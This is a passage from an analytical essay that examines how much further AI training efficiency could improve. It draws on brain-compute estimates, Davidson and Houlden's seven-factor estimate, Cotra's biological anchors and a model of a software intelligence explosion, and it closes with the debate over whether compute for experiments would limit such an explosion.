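The experimental results are mixed. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting a separate law to each optimiser gave unreliable constants, while a law with shared exponents and a separate efficiency multiplier for each optimiser was much more stable. The data can therefore be fitted without different exponents, but this doesn't show that the exponents are equal. Small differences would be hard to detect in any case. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 of Chinchilla's data points and found that the exponent for the best model size is over forty times less certain than the original paper stated.

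In simpler settings, the exponent can change. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compares optimisers on models that train only a final layer on top of fixed random features. The error fell with model size as 1/N^0.12 under ordinary gradient descent and as 1/N^0.31 under a method that corrects each step for the geometry of the problem. At those rates, halving the error would take a model about 320 times larger with gradient descent and about 9 times larger with the other method. Ramani and Jain caution that the advantage may shrink in large language models. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms. In that study, building in the fact that forces rotate with the molecule changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

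The transformer also had a steeper scaling curve than the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so architecture can affect the exponent, contrary to the common view that it affects only the constants. Exponents seem most likely to change when a new design captures a regularity in the data that the old one didn't. Physics has exact symmetries that a design can use, but nobody knows of an equally powerful symmetry in language.

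### Sorting and matrix multiplication

Sorting by comparing pairs of items has a proven limit. A list of n items can start in any of n! orders, and a comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Any method therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons, or 18.5 million for a million items. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, needs about 500 billion. Merge sort, which combines small sorted lists into larger ones, needs about 19 million, roughly 26,000 times fewer than bubble sort and less than 3% above the limit.

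The limit applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing numbers. Counting sort instead uses each number as an address. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) puts it at only about 4n steps, though it works only for whole numbers in a limited range. Proofs about one kind of neural network could likewise fail to apply to another.

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in neural networks. The school method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. According to *Partial and weighted matrix multiplication* (2024), the exponent fell to 2.3755 in 1990 and has fallen very slowly since. It provably cannot go below 2, and mathematicians conjecture that 2 is achievable.

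Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used an AI system to help lower the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). For matrices of width 10,000, the whole improvement since 1990 would save 4% of the operations, even if the methods had no overhead. Researchers knew that a broad version of the main technique could never get below 2.3078. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) reports that preprints from OpenAI have now established a bound of 2.25 with a new framework. The 2.3078 limit applied only to the older technique, and a plateau in neural network efficiency could likewise reflect the limits of current methods rather than a fundamental limit.

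These exponents have had almost no practical value. The 1990 algorithm and its successors have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. Practical speedups came from other sources. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test in which a standard numerical library multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices over 3,000 times faster than a plain Python loop. Such libraries normally keep the n³ method but use compiled code and move less data.

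### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson collected algorithms for 113 problems from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Progress came in large, infrequent steps, and about half of the problems saw little or no improvement after the first algorithm. Some of these were already at their limit and others may be intractable or neglected, but the survey doesn't separate these cases. Another 14% of the problems improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one didn't.

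The gains depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Share of problems improving faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

This resembles the scale-dependent innovations in machine learning. However, the survey covers only exact algorithms and their worst cases, whereas a neural network needs only a good approximation on typical inputs. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) looked at fewer fields and found software gains 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains.

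### Chess programs on old computers

Chess is a closer parallel to learning, because playing strength comes in degrees and nobody knows what perfect play looks like. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, estimated how well the 2016 program Stockfish 8 would play on older machines. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, corrected the estimate using measured speeds. It found that Stockfish 8 would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on an ordinary 1997 computer. Programs did not actually reach that level on ordinary computers until around 2006. The follow-up estimates the total gain from software at two to three orders of magnitude.

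| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Stockfish matches Kasparov's rating of about 2860 when it examines roughly 90,000 positions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, examined 200 million a second according to the blog post *Chess*, or 36 billion in three minutes. That is about 400,000 times as many, but the ratio overstates the saving in computation, because Stockfish does more work on each position and Deep Blue used special-purpose chips. Computer and human ratings may also not be exactly comparable.

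The table shows diminishing returns in both directions. At the top, Stockfish loses less than 100 points from a 16-fold cut in computation, while at the bottom it loses more than 500 from a fourfold cut. No program plays well on a slow enough machine, and the author guesses that the saving will stay below a factor of 1,000. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran the test the other way round and found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times the compute to match the 2021 version in fast games, a gain of about 1.5-fold a year.

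These figures measure the compute needed to play and exclude the compute used to improve the program. Stockfish's developers test changes over thousands of games, and the program depends on that testing much as a distilled model depends on its teacher's training. Chess is therefore evidence that software can reduce the compute needed to run an existing skill by a factor of hundreds, but it is much weaker evidence about the compute needed to acquire a new one.

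A far larger gain would have to come from a change in how computation grows, as happened for the 14% of problems in the survey that escaped exponential growth. Training starts from a better position, because under the re-fitted law its compute grows only as a power of the accuracy. That power is about 5.6, which is high enough that a method that lowered it could save an enormous amount of compute at large scale. Such improvements have been rare even for well-defined problems. Between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm whose computation grew as n² had about a 0.5% chance per year of being replaced by one whose computation grew as n.

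## Estimates of the room left, starting from the human brain

The mathematical limits are too loose for forecasters to use, so most estimates of the room for improvement start from the human brain. The brain shows that a learner can become an expert with a finite amount of computation. If AI systems need more than that, better software could in principle reduce their needs to the same level. Forecasters then allow for software that improves on the brain, since the brain was under no evolutionary pressure to be perfect at programming or mathematics.

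### The brain's computing power

The main estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that people can do, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

This range comes from counting signals. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects this to cover learning too, though he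 calls learning a significant source of uncertainty.

His other methods give a wider spread:

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Counting signals through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from image classifiers to the visual cortex and then the brain | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
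| Comparing communication inside the brain with that of supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Upper bound from the brain's energy use | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |

The image-classifier method shows how much guesswork these figures involve. One efficient classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognize. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because the classifier falls short of human vision. He then assumes that classifying images uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, but he describes his values for both adjustments as "very made-up".

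Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* responds to a blog post that puts the figure at 10^21 FLOP/s and describes even that as too low. Carlsmith warns that neuroscientists can't reliably measure what a neuron computes in a living animal, and that the experts he found may have leaned towards low estimates. His figures also leave out memory and communication, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does.

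Carlsmith's (2020) estimate isn't a minimum either. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* compares estimating the brain's compute to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge like it, but a better design might need far fewer.

### A lifetime of computation

A person who has lived for 10^9 seconds is about 32 years old. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that person's brain has done

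10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much (2.7 orders of magnitude). The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power:

| Brain's computing power (FLOP/s) | Computation in 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | Largest training run, relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
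| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times less |

A higher estimate for the brain therefore means less room for software to improve. Within Carlsmith's main range, the gap is from 0.7 to 4.7 orders of magnitude. At 10^21 FLOP/s, today's training methods would already be more efficient than human learning.

Even with an exact figure for the brain, the comparison would be loose because, as with training data, the brain and the model end up with different skills. Much of a brain's lifetime computation goes into movement, vision and social life, which AI companies don't need to reproduce to get a good programmer. The brain figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped how the brain learns, just as the figure for a model leaves out its developers' earlier experiments. Finally, Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run the right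 software, without claiming that anyone could produce that software by training a network for 10^24 FLOP.

### Whether the brain is already close to the limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as good as any conventional learning machine could be with the same energy, size and experience. Much of his case concerns hardware. The brain runs on about 10 watts by his figures, and he calculates that signalling along its wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt and that the multiplications at its synapses need a similar amount. Neurons are a million times slower than computer chips, but he thinks the low speed is sensible because running a brain at a chip's speed would take around 10 megawatts.

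The physical limits are less clear than this suggests. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Forethought calculates that chips could reach 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule before hitting this limit, compared with about 10^13 today, a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude on top of any gain from software. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is nearly 6 orders of magnitude short of the same limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell's tighter bounds come from engineering choices, such as using analog signals, rather than from physics. Cannell replies that he meant only conventional computers, not reversible designs that avoid erasing bits. Jess Riedel and David Wolpert, two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, also doubt that the brain is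 near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* and *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, both 2020).

This disagreement hardly matters for software, because energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, while software efficiency is how much a learner learns from each operation. The brain could be excellent hardware running a mediocre learning algorithm, just as a perfect chip running bubble sort would still waste nearly all of its comparisons on a long list.

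Cannell does offer some evidence about algorithms. People can recognize an object within 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves the brain's visual circuits time for only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence. Networks trained on natural images develop features like those in the first visual area of the cortex. Evolution and engineers arrived at similar solutions independently, which Cannell takes as a sign that the solutions are good.

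The evidence from vision is fairly persuasive about vision, but less so about reasoning or research, which evolution had much less time to improve. The need to finish within a hundred steps also rules out many algorithms for the brain. An animal can't spot a predator with a method that takes a million sequential steps, but a chip can run that many in about a millisecond. If the best learning algorithms need long chains of steps, evolution couldn't have produced them.

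Cannell seems to make a mistake when he compares how much practice people and programs need. He says that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the level of a human Go champion after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But he also says it trained on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each. That is 400 million positions, or about 4 million games at the 100 positions per game he uses elsewhere. Carlsmith gives a similar figure, about 5 million games, for AlphaZero's predecessor. Even if AlphaZero reused some positions, it probably needed far more games than a professional.

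In the comments on the reply to his essay, Cannell concedes that his software argument is "softer and less quantitative" than his hardware argument. He bases it partly on having predicted that larger networks would keep improving. His prediction that a model would need slightly over 10^14 parameters to match people on language benchmarks has held up less well. Frontier models already beat most people on many such tests with about 5 × 10^12 parameters, by Dwarkesh Patel's estimate.

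Cannell still sees room for better software. He thinks anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model in a month or less on about 1,000 graphics chips. At 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, that is roughly 10^24 FLOP, about 500 times less than the largest training run used. He therefore disagrees with the optimists mainly about how far software could improve on human learning.

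### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, has the most detailed estimate of that further room. They start from a future AI system that can fully automate AI research, and estimate how much more efficient its training could become before reaching effective limits.

They assume that training this system takes 10^28 FLOP and that, once trained, it matches a human expert for the same amount of computation. If a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, the system's training is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Both figures are uncertain, so they widen the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to a range of 2 to 6.

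The estimate of the room left depends on the assumed size of the training run. A training run of 10^28 FLOP is 20 times larger than the largest published estimate. If developers can automate AI research with less compute, their software will already be closer to the limit. Forethought's earlier note assumed a run of 10^29 FLOP, which is one reason its estimate of the remaining room is slightly higher, at about 12 orders of magnitude.

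Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways to improve on human learning:

| Improvement | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on much more data | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | Chinchilla law applied to the brain |
| Learning only relevant material | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | How experts spend their time |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess, with some related evidence |
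| Removing the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Known constraints, guessed gain |
| Going beyond the most able people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Known variation, guessed gain |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |

Multiplying the low values gives 10 × 3^6, or about 7,300, which is nearly 4 orders of magnitude. The high values give 9 × 10^13, or nearly 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think 14 seems extremely high and that they may have counted some gains twice, so they lower the upper estimate to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to reach human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

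### How much evidence supports the seven factors

The figure for relevant material is the most directly supported. A machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning in the field, and also spent years studying history and poetry. These limits alone support a factor of at least three. But skills learned in other subjects can transfer, and someone who had studied only machine learning since birth would probably be a poor researcher.

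Newer text collections save compute, and Allen-Zhu and Li's networks learned less when their training data included junk text. These results suggest that better material helps. But both comparisons start from poor text, much worse than a textbook by a good teacher, so a 300-fold gain over human education would have to come mostly from teaching methods that nobody has tried.

The brain sends signals slowly, can't reuse the same connection strengths in different places, and can adjust each synapse only in response to what happens nearby. Neural networks don't have these physical constraints. During training, for example, the backward pass computes how every parameter affected the error. Davidson and Houlden admit that it is hard to know how much this helps. Chips also have constraints that the brain lacks, such as the time and energy needed to move data to and from memory.

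People clearly differ in ability, but converting those differences into training compute takes guesswork, because there is no agreed way to convert IQ points into FLOP. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best mutations and extending the same kinds of change might raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points, but nobody has tested this. Better coordination is an odd item on the list, because it helps a team of AI systems do more together but doesn't make training any one of them more efficient.

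Current AI systems give a further reason to doubt the estimate. They already train on far more data than a person sees, and they are free of the brain's physical constraints. If these two advantages improve efficiency by about 1,000 and 17 times, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, today's systems should be about 17,000 times more efficient than people. But if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and the model from the largest training run is as capable as a person, that run was 500 times less efficient than a person. Everything else about today's methods would then have to be about 9 million times worse than in the brain. That may be true, in which case better algorithms could save a huge amount of compute. The simpler explanation is that one or both advantages are much smaller than the estimate assumes.

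Double counting is also hard to avoid, because removing physical constraints, going beyond the most able people and inventing a better learning algorithm are all ways of improving the same algorithm. The first two factors even conflict, since one requires the brain to see more data and the other drops much of the data it already sees. Lowering the top of the range by four orders of magnitude is a reasonable response, but the calculation doesn't show that four is the right number.

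On the other hand, multiplying seven high values assumes that every factor turns out high. If the factors were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the product would have a 90% chance of being between about 7 and 11 orders of magnitude. That range includes no cut for double counting. Its top is close to Davidson and Houlden's 10, and its bottom is well above their 4. But the same two people guessed most of the factors, so if they were too optimistic about one, they were probably too optimistic about others.

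Davidson and Houlden question their own estimate because gains this large would far exceed any on record. They cite a 100-fold reduction over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2, and know of no much larger example. This is weaker evidence against their estimate than it seems, because it measures savings on an old capability, whereas they are estimating how far capabilities could still rise.

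### Testing the claim that the brain is undertrained

More data is the largest of the seven factors, and the only one calculated from a formula. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. If a brain with 10^14 synapses takes in one data point a second for 30 years, it gets about 10^9 data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Davidson and Houlden treat synapses as parameters and data points as tokens, and infer that a smaller brain with more experience could do as well with much less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the re-fit of the Chinchilla law, calculated for them that this would reduce the computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

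The arithmetic is easy to check. With the re-fitted constants, the law gives the brain a loss of

L = 1.817 + 482/(10^14)^0.348 + 2085/(10^9)^0.366 = 1.817 + 0.006 + 1.060 ≈ 2.88 nats.

Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. The network that reaches the same loss with the least compute has about 290 million parameters and trains on 7 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, while the brain's takes 6 × 10^23. The saving is about 49,000-fold, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. The originally published constants give a similar saving, from a network with 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens.

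The formula supports a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, but it also implies that a model with 250 to 290 million parameters would match a human brain. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could train the smaller model in about nine hours. Its loss would be 2.88 nats, equivalent to guessing among about 18 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. Such a model can write passable sentences but can't do a person's job.

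Applied to the brain, the law also wrongly implies that Chinchilla should be far more capable than any person. Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the brain's 6 × 10^23, and according to the law the brain is undertrained while Chinchilla is not. Yet Chinchilla got about a third of the questions on MMLU wrong and could not have replaced a researcher.

The calculation shows that the Chinchilla law, with constants fitted to language models, doesn't describe the brain. The formula's estimate of the saving and its prediction that a tiny model would match a person both come from the same loss of 2.88 nats, so we can't accept the estimate and ignore the prediction.

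A defender of the estimate could answer that the brain follows a similar law with better constants. That is plausible, since people learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that models need. But a brain that learns more from each data point is also less short of data. Suppose that one human data point is worth some number of tokens to a network, and leave the rest of the re-fitted law unchanged. The saving then shrinks quickly:

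| Tokens that one human data point is worth | Parameters in the cheapest equal learner | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 million | 49,000 times |
| 100 | 34 billion | 450 times |
| 1,000 | 340 billion | 50 times |
| 10,000 | 3 trillion | 7 times |
| 100,000 | 20 trillion | 2 times |

Models train on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in. If most of that gap exists because the brain learns better, giving the brain more data would help little. The full factor of 100,000 applies only if the brain learns no more from each data point than a 2022 network does. The table's estimates would change if a synapse were also worth several parameters, since the brain would then need more data to make full use of its size.

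The choice of one data point per second matters too. Cannell counts about 10 billion moments of experience in a lifetime, each with about 100,000 bits of visual information after compression, for a total of 10^15 bits. He estimates the brain's synapses can also store about 10^15 bits, and thinks the match is probably not a coincidence.

The brain may still be somewhat undertrained. People keep learning into old age, and Davidson and Houlden point out that no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. A factor of up to 10 therefore seems reasonable, but the evidence for 100,000 is very weak. Replacing their 1 to 5 orders of magnitude with 0 to 1 leaves 3 to 10 orders of magnitude above human learning, before any cut for double counting. This is close to their final range of 4 to 10, because their cut for double counting lowers the top of the range by as much as this correction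 does. Applying both would give 3 to 6 orders of magnitude above human learning, and 5 to 12 in total.

### Cotra's cap

An earlier forecast, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), allowed for much less progress. It estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. She made several estimates based on biology, ranging from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all of evolution.

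She then assumed that better algorithms would lower the requirement by at most about 2 orders of magnitude for the estimate based on a human lifetime and about 5 for the one based on evolution. She allowed a larger reduction for the higher estimates because a requirement that high would suggest that the methods of 2020 were very inefficient.

These caps were also guesses. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into trends in algorithmic progress. She assumed software would improve 30% a year, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the forecast, puts the actual rate at 200%. Software would take nearly 18 years to reach her lowest cap, a 100-fold improvement, at 30% a year. At 200%, or tripling each year, it takes a little over four years, so software would have passed that cap in 2024. Six years at that rate is a gain of 2.9 orders of magnitude, which would leave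 about 2 orders of magnitude before her highest cap.

The low cap could still be right. Much of the measured gain comes from better data and from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. Cotra's cap also applied to the compute needed for one very demanding capability, whereas researchers have measured savings on much easier ones.

Cotra's cap also applies to the room downward, whereas Davidson and Houlden's ceiling applies to the room upward. If there is less room downward than upward, as Davidson and Houlden assume, her cap could be roughly right without ruling out their ceiling. However, their largest factor, Besiroglu's 4.5 orders of magnitude, is a downward saving. It is the reduction in compute needed to match the brain, but they used it to support an estimate of how far software could surpass the brain.

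## What the limits imply for the pace of AI progress

A distant limit matters to a forecast only if software can get close to it within the forecast period. At steady rates of progress, most of the estimated room for improvement would take many years to use up. Common estimates of recent software progress are threefold and tenfold a year, and the estimated rate at constant training compute between 2017 and 2025 is 1.9-fold a year.

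| Room left | At 1.9 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 6 OOMs | 22 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 11 OOMs | 39 years | 23 years | 11 years |
| 16 OOMs | 57 years | 34 years | 16 years |

These are probably minimum times, because progress would slow before it stopped. If human researchers continue at anything like their present pace, the limit makes no difference for at least five years, whether it is 6 or 16 OOMs away. It matters much sooner if AI systems take over the research.

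### The feedback loop

AI companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all of this research without people. Better software would provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software further, all on the same chips. But each further improvement would be harder to find. If the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh this difficulty, progress keeps getting faster, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion.

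Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper, the source of the 6 to 16 OOMs, turns this into three equations:

rate of improvement of S = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS.

S is the level of software, R is research effort, L is the amount of thinking done for research, and C is the fixed amount of compute available for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d set the starting pace. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The third equation makes the amount of thinking proportional to the level of software, so better software increases research effort.

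Substituting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = constant · S^(λα − β).

Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λα/β is greater than 1. This ratio is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which make r equal to 1.2. With these values, each doubling of software raises the pace by 23% through extra research and lowers it by 16% because ideas are harder to find, for a net increase of 3.5%.

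### Estimates of r

The value of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to one measurement. Between 2012 and 2022 or so, the training efficiency of image-recognition networks doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjust the figure as follows:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
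| Developers also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limit | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are guesses, and the paper's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The step from 3 to 1.7 multiplies r by 9/16, or 0.56, the ratio of two published doubling times for image recognition. This step has some independent support, since the constant-compute estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply a similar discount of about one half. But those estimates depend almost entirely on the replacement of the LSTM, so the right discount for a period without such a change could be much larger.

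How much r falls depends on how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden assume that software was about 10 OOMs from its limit and would advance about 3 OOMs by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5. If the limit was only 5 OOMs away, the same advance would lower r by 1.0, to 0.7, and progress would slow from the start. The simulations leave out this connection because they draw r and the distance to the limit as separate parameters. A near limit would therefore slow progress more than they suggest.

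### Where the acceleration stops

In the basic equations, software becomes infinite in a finite time whenever r is above 1. To prevent this, the model lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. After software has covered a fraction x of the distance, measured in doublings,

r = r₀(1 − x),

where r₀ is the starting value. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens at

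x = 1 − 1/r₀.

With r₀ = 1.2, that is one-sixth of the distance, or about 1.8 of 11 OOMs. With r₀ = 2.4, it is 58%, or 6.4 OOMs. Progress continues after that point, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The model is expressed in doublings of software rather than OOMs, and the paper's conversion between them is not quite consistent. The paper treats each OOM as one year of recent AI progress, because effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. It attributes half of that progress to software, so a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress. It also assumes that software doubles every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. One OOM is then 8 doublings, and 11 OOMs are 88. But the paper also says that training efficiency doubles every six months and that each such doubling is worth two doublings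 of software, which makes 11 OOMs only 73 doublings. The paper may therefore overstate the number of doublings available by about a fifth, though this doesn't affect the fraction of the distance at which acceleration stops.

### A worked example

The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. In a survey of five AI researchers, estimates of how much this would speed up AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. For software alone, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. At the median, software would double about every 11 days instead of every three months.

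With all parameters at their medians and 88 doublings to the limit, the equations give about 15 doublings of accelerating progress in less than five months. Software progress peaks at about 10.5 times today's pace, then slows down. There are about 35 doublings in the first year, about 11 in the second, and about 4 in the third, which is today's annual rate.

The initial boost therefore matters much more than the feedback. A constant eightfold pace would give 32 doublings in the first year. At the median values, Davidson and Houlden's scenario is closer to a short burst of very fast progress than to an explosion, although it still fits more than four years of AI progress into one.

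They also ran many simulations with parameters drawn at random from their ranges. In 57% of them, software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. Adding the time needed to retrain each new generation of models changed these figures by no more than two percentage points, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training.

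How much the distance to the limit matters depends on r. With the other parameters at their medians, the equations give the following amounts of AI progress in the first year:

| Distance to the limit | r₀ = 1.2 | r₀ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| 6 OOMs | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 11 OOMs | 4.4 years | 10 years |
| 16 OOMs | 5.1 years | 15 years |

At the lower value of r, progress slows so early that ten extra OOMs of room add less than two years. At the higher value, software uses up most of its room in the first year, so the limit largely determines the result. The same pattern appears in a variant of the paper's simulation that starts before full automation. For that variant, Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance by 3 OOMs. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years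 of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%.

Three years of AI progress in one year is therefore possible even if the limit is fairly near, but ten years of progress in one requires both a distant limit and a high r. If better software can add only 5 to 12 OOMs, as the corrected estimate in the previous section suggests, ten years of progress in one is rather unlikely.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

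Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett as doubting that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude (OOM) of algorithmic progress. At eight times the recent pace, software would improve by that much in about three months, and progress would then slow down. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the acceleration also ends after one OOM if r is 1.2 and the limit is 6 OOMs away.

One reason to expect an early stop is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If experiments limit progress, a million more automated researchers would mostly wait for results. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More thinking can make up for a lack of compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many researchers there are.

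For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. Research effort is then

R = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L).

If C and L both start at 1, R is also 1. Raising L to 900 while C stays at 1 raises R only to 1.998, and no value of L can raise it to 2. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1. With equal weights, research effort (R) is then the square root of the product of C and L, so the same 900-fold increase in thinking (L) raises it 30-fold.

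*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how four AI companies divided their spending between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. In this version of the model, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that compute and thinking replace each other easily.

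The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment gets more expensive, so cheaper chips don't let labs run more experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion.

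The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. An error in that ratio is harmless if the true ratio has stayed constant, but if it has changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate suggesting that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

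Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so automated researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but not for those that must stay close to the frontier, because the same algorithms let developers train a more capable frontier model, and the number of full-size tests stays the same. Davidson and Houlden answer this second case better by noting that past growth in compute didn't allow more frontier-sized experiments either, because the frontier grew too, yet software kept improving. Automated researchers might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

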